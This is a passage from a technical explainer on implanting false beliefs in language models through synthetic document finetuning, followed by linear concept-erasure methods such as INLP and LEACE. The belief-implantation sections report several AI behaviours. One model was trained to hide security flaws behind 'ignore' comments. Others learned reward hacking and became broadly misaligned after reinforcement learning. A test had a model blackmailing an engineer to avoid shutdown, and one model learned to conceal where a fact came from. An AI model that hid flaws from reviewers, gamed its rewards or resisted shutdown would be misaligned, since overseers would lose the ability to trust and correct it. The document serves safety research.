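where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Slocum and colleagues use $r = 64$. For a square matrix with 8,192 rows, the adapter has about one million trainable numbers, compared with 67 million in $W$. ROME's update has the same form with $r = 1$.

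### Testing belief depth

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in its original training. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. The facts fall into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
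| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic knowledge |

Wang and colleagues had classed the cake claim as egregious.

The researchers compared SDF with prompting and AlphaEdit. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and kept the most effective one. For AlphaEdit, they broke the universe context into single-sentence edits, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F.

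Slocum and colleagues tested generality in three ways. They asked the model to do a practical task, such as writing code for a smart oven, and they asked about a consequence of the claim, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for rough estimates, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one better, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers.

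Prompting and SDF both did well on these tests, but egregious facts were less reliable in the practical tasks. A model with the false law of gravity adjusted its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. SDF also worked when the researchers asked questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

AlphaEdit mostly failed. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because AlphaEdit is designed for a short subject and a short answer, and many of these claims need context. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short enough to edit but doesn't identify the amendment. Adding the context makes the edit less precise, because AlphaEdit then attaches the new answer to a representation of the whole phrase. Using many more rewordings of each claim didn't consistently help. The result therefore shows that AlphaEdit is unsuited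 to implanting a detailed story, a harder task than replacing one name with another.

### Challenges and longer reasoning

Prompting did much worse when the researchers challenged the model. They told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from first principles, or asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 argued against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, whereas models trained with SDF usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade Sonnet 4 of it.

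SDF was less reliable for egregious facts. After training on the inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Wang and colleagues found the same inconsistency in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The probability that the original model gives to the false answer is a fairly good predictor of how well SDF will work. This probability explained about 60 percent of the variation between facts on most of Slocum and colleagues' measures.

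More time to reason made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, which reasons before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions. When asked about baking cakes, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. Models switched between the implanted claim and the true one during their reasoning in at most about 10 percent of cases. But the researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning, because beyond that the model only repeated itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that can make good use of much longer reasoning.

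### Truth probes

A model could learn to act as if cakes bake at 450°F while still representing the claim as false. To check for this, the researchers used truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Given the activation $h$ at the last token of a statement, the probe computes

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}},$$

where training on known true and false statements sets $w$ and $b$. Slocum and colleagues trained theirs on general knowledge questions, using activations from layer 35. They counted an edit as successful if the probe classified the statement about 450°F as true and the one about 350°F as false.

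By this measure, SDF succeeded with most facts except the egregious ones, but so did prompting. Since prompted models often gave up the claim under pressure, passing this test is weak evidence of belief. The probe may partly detect which statements fit the current context.

The researchers also ran a stricter test with what they call adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every topic. If any single direction in the activations separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge, such a probe has a good chance of finding it.

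These probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all the SDF facts dated after the training data ends and three of the five dated before. So only the most plausible falsehoods were indistinguishable from genuine knowledge by this test.

### Whether a distinguishable fact is a disbelieved one

Slocum and colleagues argue that a probe's success doesn't show that the model disbelieves the claim. A person can remember reading a fact in a newspaper and still believe it, and similarly an implanted fact may carry traces of how the model learned it. The true implanted facts in the experiment partly control for this, because a probe that only detected synthetic training would misclassify them.

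That control doesn't remove every difference. The researchers found that one adversarial probe relied on features for truth and falsehood, but also on a feature for hypothetical situations and one for how normal a text seems. The synthetic documents contain words such as "surprising" more often than web text does, and the probe may have relied on this difference. The hypothetical feature is harder to dismiss as unrelated to belief, because representing a claim as hypothetical is close to not believing it.

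This difference is harmless when the goal is to update a fact, as long as the model still applies the fact. But it is a weakness in a safety test that depends on deceiving the model, because a more capable model might learn to use it. Even the models in this study often named the implanted belief when the researchers asked whether they had any surprising beliefs. Wang and colleagues propose a stricter standard, under which a model couldn't tell its implanted falsehoods from its true beliefs even after being finetuned to do so.

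Behaviour can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a model may act on a claim that it rejects on reflection. Wang and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Haiku to hide security flaws in code and trained it to believe that human reviewers skip any code that follows a comment such as "ignore the below code". The model sometimes added these comments, but when it read descriptions of both the true and the false situation, it almost always recognised the claim as false.

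Role-play is another explanation for such behaviour. The blog post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* repeats Wang and colleagues' tests with the claim that honey spoils. Llama 3.3 70B scored 100 percent on all four of their main measures when a system prompt told it to pretend that the claim was true, so these measures can't distinguish belief from pretence. Slocum and colleagues found that pretence broke down when they also told the model to scrutinise its reasoning, but in the blog post a similar instruction made almost no difference. The post also tests whether models would act on a dangerous falsehood, that undiluted bleach is a good sports drink, but this didn't separate the finetuned model from the role-playing one as the author expected.

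Slocum and colleagues' experiments with labelled documents provide better evidence against role-play. They added a warning to the top of every document that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The model recognised the warning when asked, yet training on these documents still implanted all but the egregious facts roughly as well as training on unlabelled ones. When the researchers instead trained a model on conversations in which a system prompt told it to pretend, it didn't hold the belief once they removed the prompt. Ordinary SDF therefore seems to do something different from teaching a model to play along.

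### When later training exposes a shallow belief

A belief should also affect what a model learns later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this with reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this can become harmful in unrelated situations. Earlier researchers had used inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. They found that the model still learned to cheat but no longer became harmful in other situations.

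Jose and Stastny tried to build this remedy into the model's weights. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. On belief-depth tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the trained model expressed this view much more often than the original, even when challenged. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, on 103 coding problems that it could solve only by cheating.

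Implanting the belief through SDF made the harm worse. On a combined measure of misaligned behaviour, runs that started from the SDF model scored between 0.37 and 0.55, while runs that started from the original model scored between 0.25 and 0.36. SDF may have strengthened the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour that it was meant to break. Inoculation prompting kept scores close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

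In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences, an association the original model lacked. After training on these documents and the same reinforcement learning, the model did give more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that SDF can create a new association but has difficulty overriding an old one.

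That explanation fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that plausible facts are easier to implant, but two comparisons can't establish it. The study used one model and one set of coding problems, with four or five runs per condition. "Reward hacking is acceptable" is a value judgement, whereas Slocum and colleagues tested only factual claims. Still, the experiment shows that a model can pass the usual tests of belief depth without the belief having the expected effect on later training.

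### Documents about Claude's constitution

Anthropic uses the same technique to shape the character of its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Their main test is a fictional situation in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. This training reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

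Training on documents taught the content of the constitution better than training on the same material as conversations. The improvement also lasted through later reinforcement learning, which rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. This may explain the apparent conflict with Jose and Stastny's result, since their training rewarded cheating. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in an environment that encourages it.

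Anthropic has used these methods, along with example conversations and reinforcement learning, on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5. Some separation between knowledge and belief remains, since the models answer differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Prompting did worse in Slocum and colleagues' comparison, but they hadn't trained the model to trust the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) did that in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* They finetuned Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, putting the relevant fact in a special tag before each document. They then put a new fact in the tag and checked whether the model acted on it without mentioning the prompt as its source.

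On simple questions, the original model did this 9 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after training on 10,000. Part of the gain comes from the requirement not to mention the prompt, because the original model usually cited its source when it went along with a false fact. For facts that conflicted with the model's existing knowledge, the new method did almost as well as ordinary SDF on questions about consequences and on rough estimates, but it was weaker when a user pushed back.

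Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations from the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". These terms were common when the original model processed a false fact and rare in the trained model. They then used reinforcement learning to penalise any mention of the tag, which raised the scores further. However, they warn that this may have trained the model to conceal the source of the fact without implanting the fact any more deeply.

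A single training run is enough for any number of facts added later. But in a first trial on safety tests, the tag didn't clearly work better than putting the same text in an ordinary system prompt.

### Editing without a location

SDF shares the aim of model editing, and Slocum and colleagues call it knowledge editing. Unlike ROME, it does not specify where to edit, and training can change weights across the network. The change need not be large, since Slocum and colleagues also implanted beliefs with rank-one adapters, although these needed ten passes through the documents instead of one. Tracing is a poor guide to where an edit will work, so leaving the location to training may not be much of a disadvantage.

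A stronger objection is that SDF controls side effects only loosely. One false fact that Slocum and colleagues implanted concerned Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. After training without web text or the marker, the model could bring up Relyvrio when asked how to choose a career in health policy. Adding both made these irrelevant mentions much rarer, but the model still brought up implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

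By contrast, Højmark and Scheurer's models could state an implanted fact when asked but often did not use it in practical tasks, so the researchers removed the marker and, in some experiments, the web text. Training models to use a fact more in relevant tasks may therefore also make them bring it up more where it is irrelevant.

Other side effects vary by model. Wang and colleagues found little loss of ability in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, but large losses in GPT-4o-mini, which they attribute to the training format that OpenAI's service required. Højmark and Scheurer found that 2 to 10 percent of gpt-oss-120b's answers trailed off into gibberish, while Kimi K2.5 had almost none. Sutradhar and Roger found that ordinary SDF damaged a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones without changing its scores on standard ability tests. None of these checks is comparable to the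 locality scores used for ROME and AlphaEdit, so it is hard to say whether SDF does more damage per fact than those methods do.

### What a fact costs

Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, for a total of 20 million tokens. This cost about $80 per fact with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 nano, not including training. At the higher price, documents for 10,000 facts would cost $800,000, whereas AlphaEdit can make that many edits to a smaller model with less than a day of computing.

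Plausible facts need far fewer than 40,000 different documents. Belief usually begins to appear after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and repeating a smaller set worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones. Using 2,000 documents would reduce the price to about $4 per fact. Implausible claims benefit more from the full set. For the claim that reviewers skip code after an "ignore" comment, the rate of belief was 80 percent with 40,000 different documents and 50 percent with 2,000 repeated ones.

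A developer could also train on published news about a real event, such as the change of chief executive at Apple. Wang and colleagues found that synthetic documents taught models about recent events roughly as well as the same amount of real reporting. Retrieval still takes much less work for updating a single name, so SDF makes more sense when a model has to reason with a fact that isn't in its prompt.

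## Removing a concept from a representation: from projection to LEACE

Unlike synthetic documents and retrieval, which add information to a model, concept erasure removes it, so that a predictor can no longer recover an attribute such as gender from the model's vectors. The first methods worked on word embeddings, and later ones apply the same geometric approach to representations inside language models.

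### The gender direction in word embeddings

A word embedding gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, and differences between vectors often match relationships between words. For example, the vector for "king" minus the one for "man" plus the one for "woman" lies close to the vector for "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that the same arithmetic reproduces stereotypes, including the one in their title, which came from a popular embedding trained on Google News articles. They warned that a search engine using this embedding could rank a computer science student called John above one called Mary, even if their web pages were otherwise identical.

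Their main remedy, hard debiasing, has three steps:

1. Take ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtract one vector in each pair from the other. The main direction these differences share, scaled to length one, is the gender direction $g$.
2. Remove the gender component from every word that should be neutral, such as "nurse". The new vector is $w' = w - (w\cdot g)\,g$, rescaled to length one.
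3. Adjust pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only along $g$. A neutral word such as "babysit" is then equally close to both.

Words that are gendered by definition keep their gender component. The researchers used a dictionary to select 218 of these words, then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 of the embedding's 3 million words and phrases.

Ten crowd workers judged each of the embedding's top 150 "she" and "he" analogies. A majority considered 19 percent of the analogies to be stereotypes before debiasing and 6 percent afterwards. Debiasing also changed the embedding's answer to "he is to doctor as she is to" from "nurse" to "physician", and hardly affected its scores on standard tests of word similarity and analogy.

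Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that this kind of debiasing mostly hides the bias. They took the 500 most female-associated and 500 most male-associated words in the original embedding and grouped their debiased vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5 percent of the words, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. A classifier trained on 1,000 debiased words also predicted the original associations of 4,000 others with 89 percent accuracy.

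This happens because subtracting one direction changes how each word relates to "he" and "she" but leaves most distances between neutral words unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Bolukbasi and colleagues had also noticed such indirect associations, but had no good way to measure how much of them remained. Some of this closeness has nothing to do with gender, since nurses and caregivers do similar work. But a résumé classifier trained on biased decisions could still use these associations to favour men, which is the harm that Gonen and Goldberg consider most likely.

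### Iterative nullspace projection

Hard debiasing relies on people to think of the word pairs that define gender. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*, learns the directions from labelled examples instead:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors. Its weights form a vector $w$.
2. Replace each vector $x$ with $x - \dfrac{w\cdot x}{w\cdot w}\,w$. The classifier now gives every vector the same score, so it is useless.
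3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the larger group.

Each round of iterative nullspace projection (INLP) projects the vectors onto the null space of the classifier's weights. Several rounds are needed because a new classifier can often predict gender from directions that the previous one didn't use.

On GloVe, another set of word embeddings, a linear classifier initially separated words with male and female associations perfectly. Its accuracy was still 80.7 percent after the researchers removed ten directions defined by word pairs, but only 54.4 percent after they removed ten learned directions. After 35 rounds of INLP, it was 49.3 percent, about chance. This supports their view that text encodes gender in many ways that people wouldn't think to list.

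Each round of INLP deletes a whole direction, which also removes any other information that direction encodes. The researchers also ran INLP on almost 400,000 short biographies, using representations from BERT, an early transformer, to predict each person's profession. They trained 300 gender classifiers in sequence, and accuracy on professions fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent.

### R-LACE and a single projection

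Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) found that INLP often removes far more than it needs to. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, they described erasure as a game between a predictor and an eraser. The predictor chooses weights $\theta$ to make its total loss small, and the eraser chooses a projection $P$ that removes at most $k$ directions, to make the loss large:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_P\;\sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^\top P x_n\big)$$

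Here $y_n$ is the label of example $n$, and $\ell$ is the loss. INLP removes the direction that the current best predictor uses. The solution to this game is the direction whose removal hurts all linear predictors most, which is generally a different direction.

For classifiers, the researchers had no formula for the solution. A projection either keeps a direction fully or deletes it, which makes the search hard, so their method, R-LACE, also allows partial deletion during the search. It alternates between small improvements to $\theta$ and $P$. These are its results on the biographies with BERT's original representations. The last column measures how differently the profession classifier treats men and women. It combines into one number the differences, for each profession, between the shares of men and women whom the classifier identifies correctly.

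| Method | Directions removed | Gender accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0 | 99.3 | 79.1 | 0.145 |
| INLP | 1 | 99.0 | 79.1 | 0.137 |
| INLP | 100 | 53.2 | 71.9 | 0.099 |
| R-LACE | 1 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 0.109 |

Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 percent of the time. R-LACE therefore had to delete only one direction to remove all the gender information a linear classifier could use, and profession accuracy hardly changed. The earlier belief that gender occupies dozens or hundreds of directions apparently came from how INLP searches.

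R-LACE is adversarial, but it leaves the network unchanged and restricts the eraser to a projection. Earlier adversarial training changed the whole network to stop a classifier from recovering the attribute. In the same experiments, this worked against the classifier used in training, but a new classifier recovered gender more than 99 percent of the time.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed an even simpler method in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, a single projection along the difference between the two groups' mean vectors. It hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the neighbours of randomly chosen words less, although INLP did better on a test of stereotyped associations. The success of such a crude method was hard to explain until researchers worked out exactly what a linear predictor needs to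 detect a concept.

### Linear guardedness and equal means

Belrose and colleagues (2023) provided that explanation in *LEACE*. Let $X$ be a representation and $Z$ the label for the concept. A linear predictor outputs $b + WX$. The representation linearly guards the concept if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. A loss is convex if the loss of the average of several predictions never exceeds the average of their losses. Squared error is convex, and so is log loss, which most classifiers are trained to minimise.

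Linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same mean representation. One half of the proof starts from equal means and takes any linear predictor and any convex loss $\ell$:

1. Within group $z$, convexity means that the average loss is at least the loss of the average prediction: $\mathbb{E}[\ell(b+WX, z)\mid Z=z] \ge \ell(\mathbb{E}[b+WX\mid Z=z],\, z)$.
2. The predictor is linear, so the average prediction for the group is $b + W\,\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=z]$.
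3. All groups have the same mean $\mu$, so this average is the same constant $c = b + W\mu$ for each of them.
4. Averaging over the groups shows that the predictor's expected loss is at least that of always predicting $c$. It therefore can't beat the best constant.

The other half shows that guardedness requires equal means. For two groups, let $Z$ be 0 or 1, let $p$ be the share of examples with $Z=1$, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the group means.

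1. Under the log loss, the best constant prediction gives group 1 the probability $p$.
2. Now let the prediction depend slightly on $X$ through a weight vector $w$ that starts at zero. The gradient of the expected loss with respect to $w$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-Z)X] = p\mu - p\mu_1 = -p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

3. If the means differ, this gradient isn't zero, and a small step along $\mu_1-\mu_0$ lowers the loss. A linear predictor then beats the constant one, so the representation doesn't guard the concept.

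With more than two groups, the same argument applies to each group in turn. The quantity $p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$ is also the covariance between the representation and the label, so the condition is equivalent to this covariance being zero.

This is why a single projection along the mean difference is always enough for an attribute with two values. It makes the two means equal, which is all that is required.

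### The LEACE formula

Many transformations make the means equal, including one that sends every vector to the same point. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the vectors least on average, as measured by expected squared distance, among all transformations that multiply by a matrix and add a constant:

$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all the vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, called whitening, rescales the data so that every direction has variance one and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of the whitened covariance between the vectors and the concept. LEACE centres and whitens a vector, finds the part that varies with the concept, reverses the whitening on that part, and subtracts it from the original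 vector.

For two groups, the formula follows from the derivation of ROME's update. Let $\delta = \mu_1-\mu_0$, and suppose the eraser subtracts $Q(x-\mu)$ from each vector. The means become equal if $Q\delta = \delta$, and the best $Q$ minimises the expected value of $\|Q(x-\mu)\|^2$. ROME solves the same problem when it looks for the smallest disturbance that makes a matrix return a chosen value for a chosen key. Here the original matrix is the identity, the key is $\delta$ and the value is zero. The solution is

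$$r(x) = x - \delta\;\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

Every vector moves parallel to $\delta$, and the fraction determines how far. To equalise the group means, the average value of the fraction must differ by exactly one between the groups. Any other variation in the fraction moves vectors without bringing the means closer together. Dividing by the covariance keeps that variation as small as possible, because it gives less weight to directions in which the vectors vary a lot for other reasons. An orthogonal projection measures distance along $\delta$ without this weighting, so it usually moves vectors further than necessary.

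Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference between orthogonal projection and LEACE with two-coordinate vectors and a concept whose value is $+1$ or $-1$. The first coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, independent of the concept. The second is the sum of the first coordinate and the concept. Orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, for an expected squared change of 2. LEACE replaces it with a copy of the first, for an expected squared change of 1. Both remove the concept, but LEACE preserves the part of the second coordinate that the first can predict.

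### A worked example

Suppose two groups of equal size have means $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$, and the covariance matrix of all the vectors together is $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$. The overall mean is zero. The covariance with the concept points along $(1, 0.5)$. Whitening halves the first coordinate, which gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the projection onto that direction is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

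Reversing the whitening doubles the first coordinate again, so the eraser is

$$r(x) = x - \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}P\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}x = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\-0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}x.$$

The eraser sends $(1, 0.5)$ to $(0.5-0.5,\ -0.25+0.25) = (0,0)$, and the other mean also goes to zero. To calculate the expected squared change, let $t = 0.5x_1 + x_2$. The eraser subtracts $(t,\ 0.5t)$ from each vector, and this difference has squared length $1.25t^2$. The variance of $t$ is $0.25\cdot4 + 1 = 2$, so the expected squared change is 2.5.

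Orthogonal projection along the mean difference subtracts each vector's component along $(2,1)/\sqrt5$. The expected squared change is the variance of that component, $(4\cdot4+1)/5 = 3.4$.

INLP does even worse on these data if its classifiers are least-squares regressions. The first regression uses the direction $(1,2)$. Projecting it out leaves the means at $(0.6,-0.3)$ and $(-0.6,0.3)$, which still differ. A second round then removes the only remaining direction, so every vector becomes zero and the expected squared change is 5.

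| Eraser | Resulting matrix | Expected squared change |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | $\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-1\\-0.25&0.5\end{pmatrix}$ | 2.5 |
| Orthogonal projection | $\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.4\\-0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix}$ | 3.4 |
| INLP, two rounds | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | 5.0 |

LEACE and the orthogonal projection would give the same result if the data had the same variance in every direction. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove this in *MidSteer* for data that are centred and white. Their result covers a common method of steering language models, which subtracts an activation's component along the difference between two means.

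LEACE's smaller change to the vectors doesn't always matter. Both erasers in the example preserve only the quantity $x_1 - 2x_2$, but write it along different lines. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that a linear classifier retrained on the erased vectors makes the same predictions with either eraser, provided that its training has a unique solution and no penalty on large weights. LEACE has an advantage when there is such a penalty or when, as is typical with language models, the rest of the network stays fixed and was trained on vectors like the original ones.

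### Tests on biographies and at every layer

Belrose and colleagues first tested LEACE on the biographies. It reduced linear gender prediction to chance by removing one direction, and it ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. The profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the gap between men and women shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1 percent but widened the gap to 0.158, so most of the gain in fairness depended on keeping the original classifier. The gap can persist because erasure equalises the average representations of men and women over all biographies, while the gap is measured within each profession.

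The LEACE paper also introduces concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer of a language model. INLP is unsuitable for this because the damage it does at each layer accumulates until the model produces gibberish. As with MEMIT, an edit in one layer also changes the inputs to the next. Concept scrubbing therefore fits an eraser to the first layer's input, applies it, runs the changed vectors through that layer, fits the next eraser to the result, and continues to the last layer.

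The concept was part of speech, such as noun or verb. The table shows the average number of bits the model needs to predict each byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an orthogonal method that extends projection along the mean difference to more than two groups. The last row comes from a predictor that uses only each token's frequency.

| Condition | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
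|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random directions removed | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies only | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect, so the researchers concluded that these models, now several years old, relied heavily on part of speech. They added that using SAL alone would have made them overestimate this reliance, because SAL also damages other information. LEACE may have the same problem to a lesser degree. After LEACE was applied, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than token frequencies alone, which is hard to explain by the loss of grammatical categories alone.

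Unlike an orthogonal projection, LEACE can lengthen a centred vector, and during scrubbing the vectors in some models grew from layer to layer until the computation failed. The researchers solved this by blending LEACE's matrix with that of the orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. The blend still erases the concept, because both matrices reduce the representation's covariance with the concept to zero.

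### What the guarantee covers

LEACE guarantees that, on the data used to fit the eraser, no linear predictor of the labelled concept achieves a lower expected convex loss than a constant prediction. The guarantee does not extend to other data, because the eraser uses means and covariances estimated from a sample. He, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the groups' means may still differ on new examples. They also point out that a linear classifier trained and tested on the fitting data performs at chance by construction, so an audit that relies on this test gives no evidence that the erasure holds on other data.

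Convex loss also differs from accuracy. Suppose that after erasure a representation is a single number, with values $-1, -1, 2$ in one group and $1, 1, -2$ in the other. Both means are zero, so the representation guards the group label perfectly. Yet guessing the group from the number's sign is right two times out of three. If the number were a hiring score with a cutoff at zero, one third of the first group and two thirds of the second would pass. The guarantee makes average linear scores equal between groups, but it doesn't ensure equal decisions when a cutoff is applied.

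LEACE's guarantee does not cover nonlinear predictors, which can often still recover the concept. This is why *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) uses a form of LEACE only as the first of two stages. LEACE also does not guarantee that performance on other tasks is preserved, as *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) notes, and tasks that correlate with the erased concept are most at risk.

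## What information survives erasure and what erasure costs

LEACE equalises the average representations of two groups, regardless of the task the representations are used for. This causes problems when the task and the attribute are associated, as in a medical case that He and colleagues examined. A hospital wants to help other researchers train detectors for a collapsed lung. It shares an embedding of each chest X-ray, the vector that an image model computes for the whole picture, instead of the X-ray itself. But the embedding can also reveal that a patient has a chest tube, and therefore has had invasive treatment.

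Doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so the two often occur together. In 19,237 X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand, 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without a tube.

### What the diagnosis alone reveals

Anyone who knows the diagnosis can make a good guess about the tube without seeing the embedding. He and colleagues call this imputation. They distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what the embedding reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A hospital that lets others detect collapsed lungs has already accepted imputation, so it has reason to prevent only conditional leakage.

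They measure both with the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a random patient with a tube gets a higher score than a random patient without one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Let $\pi_1$ be the share of patients with a tube who have a collapsed lung, and $\pi_0$ the share among patients without a tube. Someone who scores patients only by diagnosis ranks a pair correctly when only the patient with the tube has the diagnosis. The pair ties when both have it or neither does. The AUC is therefore

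$$\pi_1(1-\pi_0) + \tfrac12\big[\pi_1\pi_0 + (1-\pi_1)(1-\pi_0)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{\pi_1-\pi_0}{2}.$$

With $\beta = \pi_1-\pi_0$, the most that the diagnosis alone can achieve is

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{|\beta|}{2}.$$

Suppose 90 percent of patients with a tube and 30 percent of those without one have the diagnosis. Then $\beta$ is 0.6 and the ceiling is 0.8. In the Dunedin data, $\beta$ is about 0.77 and the ceiling is 0.886.

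An attacker (a model used to infer the tube) can exceed this ceiling only through conditional leakage, but one that stays below it may be using conditional leakage too. With the Dunedin proportions, only about a fifth of the pairs have the same diagnosis, so success on them hardly affects the overall score. He and colleagues therefore also calculate a conditional AUC, which compares only patients with the same diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis doesn't help on this measure, so a score clearly above 0.5 indicates leakage.

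### Why two kinds of erasure exclude each other

An eraser can equalise the average embeddings of patients with and without a tube over the whole population, as LEACE does, or separately within each diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that both can't hold if the diagnosis and the tube are associated and the embeddings still contain a linear signal of the diagnosis. The proof is short:

1. Take any linear score for a collapsed lung, with average $g_1$ among patients who have one and $g_0$ among those who don't.
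2. If erasure holds within each diagnosis, these averages are the same with and without a tube.
3. Patients with a tube then average $g_0+\pi_1(g_1-g_0)$ and the others $g_0+\pi_0(g_1-g_0)$. The difference is $\beta(g_1-g_0)$.
4. Erasure over the whole population requires this difference to be zero. Since $\beta$ isn't zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, and the score no longer separates the two diagnoses on average.

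In the invented example, suppose the score averages 1 for patients with a collapsed lung and 0 for the rest. Patients with a tube then average 0.9 and the others 0.3. An eraser can make the two averages equal by subtracting 0.6 from the score of every patient with a tube.

| Average score after erasure | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| No collapsed lung | 0.0 | −0.6 |

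The average patient score is now 0.3 in both columns. But treated patients with a collapsed lung have become harder to tell from healthy ones, and within each row the score differs between patients with and without a tube.

Removing nonlinear information as well doesn't resolve the conflict. He et al. prove that if the embeddings are fully independent of the tube but still informative about the diagnosis, someone who knows the diagnosis can learn something about the tube from them. This can happen even when the diagnosis and the tube are unassociated. If the two were independent coin flips and the hospital published only whether they matched, that result alone would reveal nothing about the tube, but anyone who also knew the diagnosis could work out whether there was a tube.

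### Task-conditional LEACE

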